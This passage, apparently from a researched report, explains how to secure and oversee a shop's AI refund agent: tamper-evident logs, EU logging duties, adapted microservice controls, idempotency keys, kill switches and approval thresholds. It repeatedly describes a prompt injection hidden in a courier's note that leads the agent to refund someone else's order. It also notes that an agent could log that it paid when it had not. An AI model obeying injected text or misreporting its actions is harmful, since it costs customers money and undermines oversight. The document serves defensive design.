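An auditor can reasonably treat the reasoning as a lead. If it mentions the courier's sentence, the auditor knows what to test first. If it gives the missing replacement as the reason, the auditor can use a check from *Position* (2026), which is to change the supposedly decisive factor and run the model again. Here, the auditor would edit the shipping record to show that the replacement arrived. If about 70 outputs in 100 are still refund calls, the missing replacement wasn't decisive.

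Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and 21.7% relied on a model's reasoning as an account of how the model worked. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%. They still recommend reading the reasoning for communication and monitoring.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log could damage it by mistake or by following an injected instruction. AWS compares this to letting employees edit their own audit logs. In the shop, the enforcement point should write the record, because every tool call passes through it, and the agent should have no permission to change or delete entries. The record should include the agent's own text for examination, but evidence that the shop paid $30 should come from the payments service, because the agent could have written that it paid when it hadn't.

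The enforcement point can log a proposed call before running it and add the result afterward. If it logs a refund only after paying it, a crash between the two steps leaves the refund with no explanation. If the log is unavailable, the enforcement point blocks the refund.

People with access to the storage can still alter records. Booth and colleagues asked the public how agents could log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Making alteration impossible is hard, but making it detectable is much easier. A common method uses a hash, a short code that software computes from a piece of data and that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

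hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

where H is the hash function. If someone changes record 500 of 10,000, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all 9,501 hashes, so the shop should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside that person's control, such as its external auditor. Any rewriting of earlier records would then conflict with the auditor's copy.

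The chain protects only records that were written to the log. To find missing records, the shop can compare its log each day with the payments service's own list of refunds. If the service paid 41 refunds and the log holds 40, either a call bypassed the enforcement point or its record never reached the log.

Booth and colleagues also ask how to ensure non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can later deny having taken an action, and how to trace an agent's actions back to a human authorisation. In the kettle example, staff member 17 could sign a hash of the exact call with a personal key. The signature would show that someone with the key approved $30 on order 4417, but not that they read the message carefully. Logging "intent" is more doubtful, because the only intent an agent can log is more text from the model, which has the same weaknesses as its reasoning.

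If the shop uses a language model to summarise its logs, that model will also read the injected sentence in the courier's note and could act on it. The model therefore shouldn't have tools that can make payments or send anything.

### The privacy cost of full context

A trace of the fixed program can omit most personal data, but the agent's record contains addresses, past orders and the customer's message, which might mention an illness or a divorce. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, points out that debugging a slow database query rarely requires the data in the rows, while debugging a bad model response usually requires the prompt and reply. Standard tracing conventions leave out prompts and replies by default.

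Removing names and addresses before storage helps, but the stored text is then no longer what the model read, and a later test on it may give different results. The shop could instead keep the identifiers, versions, decisions and hashes in the audit record, and the text in a separate encrypted store with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date. Because the record contains only a hash of each text, the shop can delete the text without breaking the chain. It should add a random value to each text before hashing it, and delete that value with the text. Otherwise, someone could recover a short text, such as a postcode, by hashing every possibility.

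Using two stores also saves space. The agent loop sends the entire history with every model call, so a log that stores each input in full would hold the customer's message five times in the kettle run, once for each output. A log that stores each text once and refers to it by its hash avoids this.

Once the logged text is deleted, a reviewer can still establish who approved a refund and under which policy, but can no longer test what influenced the model. The deletion date should therefore depend on how long people can dispute the decision, which may be a few months for a kettle refund and much longer for a refused loan.

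### A shared format that is still changing

Companies that build agents from several vendors' products need those products to record the same things under the same names. These names usually come from OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines how programs report traces and other measurements. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for a model call that produces a response or requests a tool call, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for agents.

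The conventions have changed with nearly every release. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.37 changed how programs record chat history, version 1.38 added tool definitions and details of tool calls, and version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol. An earlier design recorded every message as a separate event, which made long conversations hard to search.

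*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026. They still had the status "Development" in August, and the new repository had no official release. A company that keeps records for years should therefore store the version of the conventions with each record, so that a later reader knows what the field names meant.

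Greptime's list covers the model, the tool descriptions and the call from the sample record. It doesn't include a policy decision, a human approval or the origin of each text, so the shop would probably have to define those fields itself. The shop should also exempt audit records from any sampling in its tracing system.

### Logging duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples. A lender's agent that assessed applications would be in this class, but the shop's refund agent probably isn't.

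Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after its release, or to monitoring by the organisation that uses it. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the period of each use and the people who verified the results. It sets no such minimum for a loan agent, and it does not mention prompts or model versions.

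Two further articles set the retention period. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. *Article 26*, published by the European Commission, applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. If logs were kept for only six months, those for a decision made in December would no longer be available to answer a question in July.

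These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules in July 2026, weeks before they were due to take effect, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk system | Logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and loans | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
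| Systems already in use or on sale before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The third row matters for agents because their models and instructions change often. A lender that starts using a loan agent in 2027 and replaces its language model in 2028 will have to decide whether the replacement is a significant change in design.

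The draft standards are meant to specify what a sufficient log contains. CEN interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This requires less than explaining a single decision. A loan agent's logs could meet the requirement by showing that the approved version ran on an ordinary application, without giving the applicant any way to learn why the agent turned them down.

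The CEN draft goes beyond the six-month minimum for keeping logs. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must arrange for its logs to last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. Harm here means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, so losing $30 wouldn't qualify, but discrimination in lending could.

In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the ISO/IEC standard had reached its last draft stage and the CEN standard had gone out for comment. CEN plans to publish its standard at the end of May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply. A lender that builds an agent before publication has to choose its log fields without a final standard, and it can't later record what the model had read.

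## Which microservice controls still apply, and which need changing?

Most of a company's existing microservice security controls still work when it adds an agent, because they check facts about a connection, a machine or a request, and those facts are the same whether fixed code or a model chose the call. Controls that rely on the caller behaving predictably need changing.

NIST's *Security Strategies for Microservices-based Application Systems* (SP 800-204, 2019), the first in a series on microservices, lists core features that include authentication and access management, service discovery, secure communication, monitoring, circuit breakers, load balancing and throttling, checks when new services join, and session handling. A later part, SP 800-204B, calls for mutual authentication between any pair of services and for access rules based on attributes, such as the caller's role.

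The other part is SP 800-207, on zero trust. A basic tenet of zero trust, according to NIST (2023), is that network location, affiliation or ownership alone is not enough reason to trust a user, service or device. SP 800-207 gives principles but no specific recommendations for implementing them, according to Tetrate's *NIST Standards for Zero Trust*. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) provides those recommendations, which use gateways, proxies and service identities to enforce the same policies wherever a service runs.

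The table sorts the main controls by how well they work when the caller is an agent. It also includes a few common controls outside the core features of SP 800-204, such as retry keys, because systems that move money usually need them.

| Control | With an agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections with mutual authentication | Unchanged | A certificate proves which program is calling, however it chose the call |
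| Service discovery | Unchanged | A registry still supplies each service's current address |
| Network segmentation | Unchanged | A closed route is closed to every caller |
| Isolation of the running process | Unchanged | The barrier is the same whatever the process tries to do |
| Secret storage | Unchanged | Ordinary code still fetches and uses the keys |
| Patching | Unchanged | Attackers can still exploit known flaws in ordinary software |
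| Validation by the receiving service | Unchanged | The service compares the request with its own records |
| Session handling | New settings | The agent's history is part of the session and must stay with one customer |
| Attribute-based access rules | New settings | The rules need facts about the task, and must apply to each call |
| Rate limits | New settings | Runs vary in length, and some loop |
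| Circuit breakers | New design | A mistaken but well-formed call returns success |
| Retry keys | New design | A model that plans again may send a fresh request with a new key |
| Compensating transactions | New design | Nobody knows in advance which steps a run will have to undo |
| Checks on new services | New design | A new tool's description can change how the model uses other tools |
| Allowlists drawn from the call graph | Weaker evidence | A permitted call no longer shows that earlier checks passed |
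| Baselines of normal traffic | Weaker evidence | Harmless runs vary, and harmful ones can look normal |

### What carries over

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks most traffic between them. The shop can give the agent's machine a route to the enforcement point and the model provider but not to the payments service. An attacker who fully controls the model's output still can't add that route.

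Isolation matters more when an agent writes and runs its own code. AWS runs agents in small virtual machines. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, recommended virtual machines over containers in its filing to NIST. Containers on one machine share an operating system kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program in one container reach the others.

Secret storage still works as long as the keys stay out of the model's history, since the model can copy anything in its history into an email. But a secure store doesn't help if the agent asks the customer for a password. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature allows requests for more input from the user partway through a task. NIST warns that such a request could be for the user's credentials, which the agent could then use to impersonate them. The protocol's specification warns developers not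 to use elicitation for sensitive information.

Operating systems, libraries and tool servers also still need patching as before. The shop should install security patches quickly, but switch to a new model version only after testing, because the new version can change the agent's behaviour on every request.

Validation by the receiving service carries over only if the service was already doing it. In the original refund program, the thirty-day rule was in the caller's code, so the payments service could pay whatever the program requested. When the agent replaces that program, the rule disappears with it. Engineers therefore need to review every service the agent can call and list the checks its old callers performed. A company that has followed zero trust closely should find few gaps.

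Some zero-trust checks also need to happen more often. The tenets listed in KubeDojo's course page *Zero Trust Architecture* include granting access per session and taking the caller's observable state into account. But an agent's state can change mid-session without any visible sign. After it reads an injected sentence in a courier's note, its code is still intact, its certificate valid and its machine fully patched. A commenter on NIST's August post about agent identity observes that with a check only at the start, "you miss the object it read on the third hop". The enforcement point avoids this by deciding whether to allow each call.

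Checks on new services need to cover more than code. A new gift-card tool whose description reads "offer a gift card before any refund" could lead the agent to issue fewer refunds. The shop should review a tool's description along with its code, store the approved text, and refuse to load the tool if the text changes. AWS counts models, plugins, tool servers and data sources, as well as code libraries, as part of an agent's supply chain.

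### Rate limits and task budgets

Rate limits, usually applied at the gateway, protect services from floods of requests and help keep credentials from being compromised, according to TechTarget's *8 fundamental microservices security best practices*. Choosing the limit is easy for a fixed program. The refund program makes at most three service calls per request, so ten requests a minute produce at most 30 calls, and a limit of 40 calls a minute leaves some room.

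An agent that handles ten messages a minute might make four calls for each, as in the kettle run, and so use up the whole limit of 40 calls a minute. If every run made 20 calls, the total would be 200. A limit of 40 would then interrupt ordinary work in a busy minute, while a shared limit of 200 would let a few long runs use up the allowance of all the others. The shop needs a limit for each run as well as one for the whole agent.

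A common design allows a burst of b calls followed by r calls a minute, so the most a run can make in t minutes is

b + r × t

With b = 5 and r = 6, a run can make five calls at once, 11 in the first minute and 365 in the first hour. The limit therefore slows a loop down but doesn't end it. Ending it requires a budget, which caps the total number of calls.

The twenty-step budget in the shop's loop covers only one run. If the agent can pass work to three other agents, each with its own limit of twenty, the task can take 80 steps. If each of those three can call three more, the total is 20 + 60 + 180 = 260. A customer who writes again also starts a new run with a full budget. Code should therefore attach the budget to the customer's claim and count every agent's steps on that claim against it.

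Counting steps is also a poor way to limit cost, because the loop sends the entire history to the model at each step. Suppose the first input has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 500. Five steps then use 15,000 input tokens in total, while twenty use 135,000, nine times as many. A budget should have separate caps for steps, tokens and money.

When a call exceeds a rate limit, it is safer for the shop's code to wait and resend the same request, as a fixed program would, than to return the error to the model. The model may respond by trying another route, such as searching the customer's entire order history, which would add to the load on a busy service. When the budget runs out, the run may have issued a refund but not yet sent the email, so code should hand the claim to staff with a list of the completed steps.

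### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker might cut off a service when half of the last twenty calls to it have failed. Suppose a model update makes the agent refund the wrong item in one in five cases. The payments service carries out each refund and returns success, so the failure rate is zero and the breaker does nothing.

A circuit breaker can also trip when the service is healthy. If the model produces a series of malformed refund calls, the payments service rejects them, and a breaker that counts rejections as failures would then cut off payments for the whole shop. The breaker for a service should count only timeouts and the service's own faults.

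The agent needs a different breaker, which counts signs of bad decisions, such as refusals by the enforcement point, proposals that staff reject, and the number of refunds in a day. If the shop pays a steady average of ten refunds a day and refunds are independent, 25 or more would occur on about one day in 21,000. A breaker that stops the agent after the 25th refund would therefore rarely trip by chance, and with refunds of $30 it would limit a bad day's payments to $750.

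This breaker would also trip after a bad batch of kettles, or if an attacker sent in enough false claims. In either case staff would take over, which would cause a delay. But if three of a day's ten refunds were wrong, the breaker would miss them, and only a check on individual refunds can catch those.

A conventional breaker works well for the connection to the model provider, because an outage there does produce errors. Thornton (2026), in *NIST NCCoE Public Comment*, describes a production system with a separate breaker for each model. If the breaker switches to a backup model, the backup may choose different steps from the same instructions, so tests of the main model don't show how the backup will behave. The shop should either test the backup just as thoroughly or send claims to staff until the main model returns.

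### A refund that goes through twice

When a reply from the payments service gets lost, fixed code can safely resend the request with the same idempotency key, because the service pays only once per key.

An agent can defeat this protection even when the payments service works perfectly. Suppose the shop's code uses the id of each tool call as the key:

1. The model outputs `call_3`, a $30 refund on order 4417.
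2. The payments service pays, but its reply gets lost.
3. The code retries with the key `call_3`. That reply gets lost too, and the code returns "refund failed" to the model.
4. The model plans again and outputs the same refund. It is a new tool call, so its id is `call_4`.
5. The payments service has no record of that key and pays another $30.

The customer now has $60 for one cracked kettle. The refund policy doesn't prevent this, because the order cost $60 and the shop had refunded only $30 of it. Nor does the $200 daily limit. On day 41 the second call would go to staff for approval, but a staff member who reads that the first attempt failed could reasonably approve it.

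The remedy is to have code derive the key from what the payment is for. If the chosen fields make the key too general, it will block legitimate refunds.

| Key made from | Repeat after a lost reply | Later refund for the other kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call id | Pays twice | Pays correctly |
| Order number | Blocks the repeat | Wrongly blocks it |
| Order number and amount | Blocks the repeat unless the amount changes | Wrongly blocks it, since both cost $30 |
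| Order number and item number | Blocks the repeat | Pays correctly |

With the last of these, the shop's code opens a claim when the complaint arrives and assigns it one kettle, item 1 of order 4417. `call_3` and `call_4` both belong to that claim, so they carry the same key, `refund/4417/1`, and the shop pays once. If the other kettle breaks in January, the code opens a new claim and assigns it item 2.

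The model shouldn't choose the item number, because if the refund for item 1 appears to have failed, it might try item 2. If a customer writes the next day to ask where the refund is, that message starts a new run, and the code should attach the run to the open claim instead of creating another. If it's unclear whether a message concerns the same kettle, the code should send the claim to staff.

The shop also has to know how its payments service handles keys. If the service deletes them after a day, a refund request repeated on the third day will go through, so the shop needs its own permanent record of which items it has refunded. The service should also reject a request that reuses a key with a different amount.

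The message in step 3 caused some of the trouble because it reported a failure when the refund's outcome was unknown. The code could have queried the payments service using the key and returned "not yet confirmed" to the model until it had an answer. This would also have stopped the agent from telling the customer that the refund had failed.

Accidental repeats are harder to prevent with emails. The shop can allow one refund confirmation per claim, but code can't reliably tell whether a free-text email is an accidental repeat or a second message on the same subject.

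### Undoing half-finished work

Some jobs change records in several services, each with its own database, so the shop can't undo the whole job in one operation. Microservice developers instead write a compensating transaction for each step, an action that reverses the step's effect. For example, to send a replacement kettle, a fixed program might reserve one in the warehouse and then book a courier. If the booking fails, the program cancels the reservation.

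The programmer knows the order of the steps and therefore what to undo at each point. An agent might book the courier first, reserve two kettles by mistake, or switch to a refund halfway through. The shop can handle this by attaching a compensation to each tool, and having code keep a list as the run proceeds:

```
after each successful call:
    undo_list.add(compensation for this call)

if the run fails:
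    for each entry in undo_list, newest first:
        carry it out
```

The newest step is undone first because it may depend on earlier ones. Each compensation also needs its own retry key, since releasing the same kettle twice would add a nonexistent kettle to the stock records.

The condition `if the run fails` is difficult to apply to an agent. A fixed program usually fails with an error, but an agent can reserve a kettle, then read that the customer would prefer a refund, issue one and finish normally. The run hasn't failed, but the warehouse is still holding a kettle that won't be shipped. To catch this, code can check at the end of every run that each reservation has a matching shipment. The warehouse can also let reservations expire after an hour, which works even if the agent's software crashes.

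The model may be the only component with enough information to detect that a step is no longer needed, so letting it request a cancellation is useful. But an injected sentence could lead the agent to cancel someone else's shipment, so these requests should go through the enforcement point like any other action.

No compensating action can really undo an email or a refund, so programmers normally put such steps last. With an agent, the enforcement point has to impose that order, for example by blocking an email that promises a replacement until the courier has confirmed the booking. This is easier if the shop uses a separate tool for replacement emails, because the rule then doesn't depend on interpreting the email's text.

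### Allowlists and baselines

When a program's code is fixed and its allowlist is drawn from its call graph, a refused call points to a bug or an intruder, and a permitted refund call shows that the program's earlier checks passed.

When an agent requests a tool it doesn't have, that doesn't necessarily mean there has been a break-in, because the model may simply have made a mistake. If this happens ten times a month, engineers who treat every case as a possible break-in will soon stop investigating. A permitted refund call shows only that the tool was available, not that the refund was appropriate. The shop should keep the allowlist as an outer limit and rely on the checks on each call for evidence.

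Some vendors think fixed lists are inadequate even as a limit. InsumerModel, which sells a way of checking what digital wallets hold, told NIST that microservice developers fix the connections between services at deployment, while an agent may meet an unknown party and must immediately decide whether to trust it. This is a problem for an agent that looks for new suppliers, but a fixed list suits the shop's refund agent well because it works with three services that the shop chose.

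Baselines have a similar weakness. Monitoring software builds a baseline from normal traffic and raises an alarm when something differs from it. The fixed refund program always looks up an order exactly once before it pays, so any other pattern deserves attention. Agents vary much more, as Yagubyan's repeated runs showed. If 5% of the shop's 1,000 monthly runs follow a new sequence, staff get 50 alarms a month. A fraudulent refund may not trigger any of them, because it can follow the most common sequence. A model update can also suddenly change the usual pattern.

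Facts that have the same meaning on every path are more useful to monitor. A payment without a lookup is still a fault, and so is a run that reads more than one customer's orders. The shop can also watch the total it pays out and the number of new email addresses it writes to.

Security companies are working on broader versions. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Elastic proposed an "Agentic SOC", named after the security operations centres where companies watch for attacks. It would learn each agent's normal behaviour, isolate suspicious agents and reverse their actions before the damage spreads. False alarms would be a problem here too, and reversing an action requires a compensation that works. Several respondents to NIST, including the monitoring software company Splunk, described the standards for observing agents as underdeveloped.

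### Extend the existing frameworks or replace them?

AWS argues that traditional controls "remain fully applicable" to agents, and that companies should extend existing security frameworks rather than replace them. It points out that familiar weaknesses, including the confused deputy, session hijacking and code injection, also apply directly to agents, and that some become more serious because agents act faster and on a larger scale than people.

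This is a sound argument against removing controls, and the table lists none that should be removed. But a control can still apply and do much less than it did before. For example, a conventional circuit breaker around the payments service is still worth having, but it won't catch any wrong refunds. AWS doesn't claim that the old controls are enough, since it also asks for behavioural testing and fixed checks outside the agent.

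AWS's other claim, that frameworks built for microservices can largely cover an agent's inputs and actions, is harder to defend. Prompt injection already undermines it for inputs. The claim is also weak for actions, because rate limits, circuit breakers, retry keys and compensating transactions all govern actions and all need changing. The double refund, for example, happens because the model plans again, but the shop has to fix it at the payments service. Safeguards added only around the model would not prevent it.

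AWS's guidance partly accounts for this. For the stage where an agent acts, it lists the threat of tool misuse, in which an attacker uses the agent's legitimate abilities for unauthorised purposes. For the reasoning stage, it recommends focused goals over broad decision-making, which amounts to letting the model decide less of the control flow.

Most organisations that wrote to NIST about agent security seem to agree with AWS that existing controls should be extended. Wallsten and Oh Lam call this "the single most common position" and attribute it to "almost everyone". They name six filers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi, but give no total, so the size of the majority is unclear. These filers want NIST to write overlays, which adapt an existing catalogue of controls to a particular kind of system.

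The same filings generally treat agents as categorically different from both traditional software and chatbots, because agents combine non-deterministic reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and many-step action at machine speed. This is consistent with using an overlay, which exists to deal with differences, but it means the overlay has to change some controls as well as add new ones. The frameworks that Wallsten and Oh Lam list from the filings include SP 800-207 but not the SP 800-204 series, so companies may have to work out much of the microservices part for themselves.

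Booth and colleagues ask how agents differ from microservices. In one reply, The Box Commons proposes that an agent's identity include a certificate of how the agent behaves, as well as what it may access. That would be valuable if behaviour were stable, but a certificate would be out of date after a change of model, instructions or tools.

Aegis Labs (2026) goes further, arguing that existing identity systems, designed for people and service accounts, don't extend well to agents, which are a third class of actor and need their own model of authorization. In a related argument under NIST's August post, a commenter from Hushmesh says that an agent inherits the weaknesses of whoever runs it, including their staff, key management and policy systems, and that these weaknesses accumulate when agents from several organizations work together. Hushmesh therefore wants a new architectural foundation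 in which outsiders can verify each of these dependencies.

The case for a third class of identity is weak for an agent inside one company. The shop can already give its agent a name, record the customer it acts for, limit a token to one refund and check each call. Even with a new class of identity, the shop would still have to write the thirty-day rule and choose the retry key. The case is stronger when agents from different organisations deal with each other. If a courier's agent asks the shop's agent to refund a damaged parcel, a valid token shows that the courier's system issued it, but not whether someone had tampered with that system or whether the courier's agent had just read an injected sentence.

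A middle position has wide support. Okta, which sells sign-in software, wants agents to be "first-class digital identities", and the telecoms company Ericsson would treat them as "new insiders" under zero trust. Wallsten and Oh Lam find a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. NCCoE describes its project as applying existing identity standards and best practices to agents.

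Both sides have commercial interests. Established companies gain if the standards fit products they already sell, while Aegis Labs, Hushmesh and InsumerModel are each promoting their own design. Writing after November's Internet Engineering Task Force meeting, Flanagan (2026) notes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that standards groups have worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades. Flanagan thinks AI brings back "some of our less adequately resolved problems at considerably greater speed and scale". If so, a new class of identity would inherit those problems too.

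Incident response needs extending because its old definitions no longer fit. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the definitions in SP 800-61, its guide to incident response, and in the US law on federal information security don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The double refund is a small example, since nobody broke in and every credential was valid. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. In November, it listed an update to SP 800-61 as future work, along with clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users.

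## Who answers for what the model chooses?

A wrong refund can involve four parties: the company that trained the model, the company that supplies a tool, the shop that connected the two, and the person who made the request. NIST has not yet clarified how responsibility is divided among them, so companies have to settle it in contracts and internal policies. A practical starting point is to hold each party responsible for what it can change.

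| Party | What it controls | What it can reasonably answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, model versions, retirement dates | Accurate test results, and notice before a version changes |
| Tool provider | The tool's code, description and results | Doing what the call specifies and reporting the true outcome |
| Deploying organisation | Choice of model, instructions, tools, permissions, policy, logs | Whether a wrong call can take effect |
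| User | The request and the facts in it | Honest information, and any approval the user gives |

Suppose the sentence in the courier's note leads the agent to refund order 5120, which belongs to someone else. The model provider can make such failures rarer but can't rule them out. The supplier of the orders software could have marked the note as outside text. But the shop gave the agent a refund tool, and only the shop could have required a check that the order belonged to the signed-in customer. Most of the practical responsibility therefore falls on the shop, as the deploying organisation, even though it built neither the model nor the tool.

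In an early ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its website chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had wrongly said that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after their trip, and the customer relied on this. Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only produced text. Still, if a company is responsible when its chatbot wrongly promises a refund, it would be odd to excuse the company when its agent wrongly pays one.

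*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the fullest official advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Its design advice is for developers, and its operating advice is for vendors and operators. It recommends that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but leaves them to decide how to divide these responsibilities.

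Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents share a task. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical payment that goes wrong after planning, retrieval and execution agents each make part of the decision. CCC and CRA (2026), two US computing-research bodies, add that accountability may be especially difficult when AI also generated the agents' code. The shop needs one owner for the whole refund process, from the customer's message to the payment, because if each agent had a separate owner, each owner could correctly report that their agent did its part.

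### What a named owner must control

AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations for its study *Reimagine 2026*. According to *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026), the study argues that people must stay accountable for what AI systems do. But naming an owner for an agent achieves little unless that person can find it, approve changes to it and stop it.

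Finding it requires an inventory. The entry for the shop's agent might be:

```
agent:           refund-agent
owner:           head of customer service
deputy:          payments engineer on duty
model:           exact version name
instructions:    version 14
tools:           set 8
may do alone:    refunds up to $100 within 30 days
needs approval:  all other refunds
last tested:     2 December 2026
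to stop:         disable identity at authorization server
```

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that companies regularly compare such a registry with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. This prevents an unregistered agent from obtaining a token for the payments service, but it doesn't catch an agent that signs in with an employee's password.

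Slow approval also makes an inventory less complete. Some organisations in the AWS study still used review processes designed for six-month IT projects. Markovic reports that some teams stop asking for permission when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. One executive said unapproved AI was ten times the scale of the unapproved software that IT departments dealt with before. The shop could reduce the temptation to skip approval by offering same-day registration for agents that only read public data and reserving the longer review for agents that can make payments or send messages.

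The owner also needs a veto over changes to the model, the instructions and the tools, since any of these changes can alter which steps the agent takes. In practice, an engineer may pick the model version, a customer-service manager may edit the instructions, and an outside vendor may update a tool's description. If the owner learns of the vendor's update only after refunds have doubled, the owner is accountable for something they couldn't control.

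ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that a company can return to one that it knows behaves well. The shop can keep earlier versions of its own instructions, but it can't restore a model that the provider has withdrawn. If a model change goes badly, staff may have to take over.

The owner must be able to end one run, disable one agent, or halt every agent that uses a particular model. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends drills and mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. The stop has to act on the software around the model, because typing "stop" into the conversation only adds text to the history, and the next output may still be a tool call.

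A drill should measure the time from the alarm to the agent's last action. Under the rate limit described earlier, a single run could make 11 calls in the first minute and 365 in the first hour. If the only person who can disable the agent is asleep, the number of wrong refunds depends mostly on the other limits, so the registry entry names a deputy.

Someone or something also has to notice that an agent needs to be stopped. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* identifies this as a separate problem from controlling access. The think tank proposes technical means of detecting and interrupting an agent that departs from its authorised purpose while its credentials and permissions are valid.

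### How much freedom to give an agent

Companies can use AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* to decide how closely to supervise each agent. It divides systems into four scopes, according to what they may change and whether a person approves the changes. AWS illustrates the scopes with a meeting scheduler, but they also fit the shop.

| Scope | What the agent may do | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
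| 1. No agency | Read and recommend, along predefined paths | Finds an order and shows staff its status |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Prepare changes, each of which a person must approve | Proposes the $30 refund on day 41 |
| 3. Supervised agency | Complete a task that a person started, within set limits and without further approval | Refunds a cracked kettle on day 12 |
| 4. Full agency | Start its own tasks and run continuously | Finds a bad batch in the complaints and refunds every buyer |

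Higher scopes require more controls. For Scope 1, basic user sign-in and a read-only account may be enough. Scope 3 needs continuous monitoring and a working off switch, and Scope 4 needs automatic containment because the agent may begin a task when nobody is present.

The matrix measures an agent's power over the outside world, not the model's power over control flow. A research agent may choose every step of a long search yet change nothing outside the software. The compiled refund procedure pays customers without approval, but its model fills in only three fields. A company needs to know both kinds of power, because the model's control over the steps determines how hard the system is to test, and the agent's power to change things outside determines how much harm an untested path can do.

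The examples in the table also put one refund agent in all four scopes. A single label for the whole agent would either make staff approve routine refunds or let the agent settle unusual ones alone. AWS avoids this by advising that autonomy be granted separately for each type of operation. An agent that handled refunds within thirty days well would not gain more autonomy over late ones as a result.

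AWS also expects some limits to be permanent, however good the agent's record, because certain actions would have unacceptable consequences. For the shop, these might include changing a supplier's bank details. AWS's study of executives compares the process of relaxing the other limits to a new employee's probation.

Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, sorts projects before they start. Markovic describes a classification tree based on whether a use involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each of the eight possible combinations has a risk level and a set of controls. This is quick, which should help with teams that stop asking. But the tree doesn't account for whether a mistake is reversible, and ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying actions by reversibility as well as by impact and likelihood.

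None of these schemes comes with evidence that companies using it have fewer incidents. They are useful mainly because they make someone decide, before the agent runs, which actions it may take alone.

### Where human approval helps

Human approval is most useful for actions that are rare, costly and hard to reverse, and where the reviewer can find out something the model couldn't. For the refund on day 41, for example, an employee can phone the warehouse, ask who promised the replacement, and decide whether the shop should honour it. Several companies that wrote to NIST, including ServiceNow, Intuit and Okta, want approval only for consequential actions. Wallsten and Oh Lam cite Docusign's example of a $1 million contract renewal that goes through without a checkpoint.

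ASD's ACSC and its partners add that designers or operators should decide when an action needs approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent. Otherwise, an attacker who can mislead the model into making a payment can also mislead it into skipping approval.

A rough calculation shows which refunds deserve a review. Reviewing is worth its cost when

p × L × c > r

where p is the chance that a proposed refund is wrong, L is the loss if it goes through, c is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches, and r is the cost of one review. Suppose 1% of proposals are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of those, and a three-minute review costs $2. Reviewing a $30 refund then prevents an average loss of 0.01 × $30 × 0.8 = $0.24, far less than it costs. The break-even amount is $250.

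The shop's $100 threshold is lower than that, which is sensible because p isn't the same for every refund. A fraudster has more reason to attempt a large one. The calculation also leaves out harms other than lost money, such as a customer wrongly told that a refund is coming.

The share of errors the reviewer catches, c, depends on how many requests the reviewer receives. If the shop required approval for every service call, 1,000 messages a month with four calls each would produce 4,000 requests and 200 hours of work. Requiring approval only for late or large refunds might produce 60 requests and three hours. If reviewers with 4,000 requests become careless and catch only 20% of the errors, the break-even amount rises from $250 to $1,000. Adding approvals can therefore make the important ones less effective.

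An agent that constantly asks for permission trains its user to approve requests just to make them stop. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack on sign-in systems in which someone who has stolen a password sends the victim repeated login requests until the victim taps "approve." NIST points out that these approvals undermine the accountability they were supposed to provide, because the log shows a person's name beside a decision that nobody really made.

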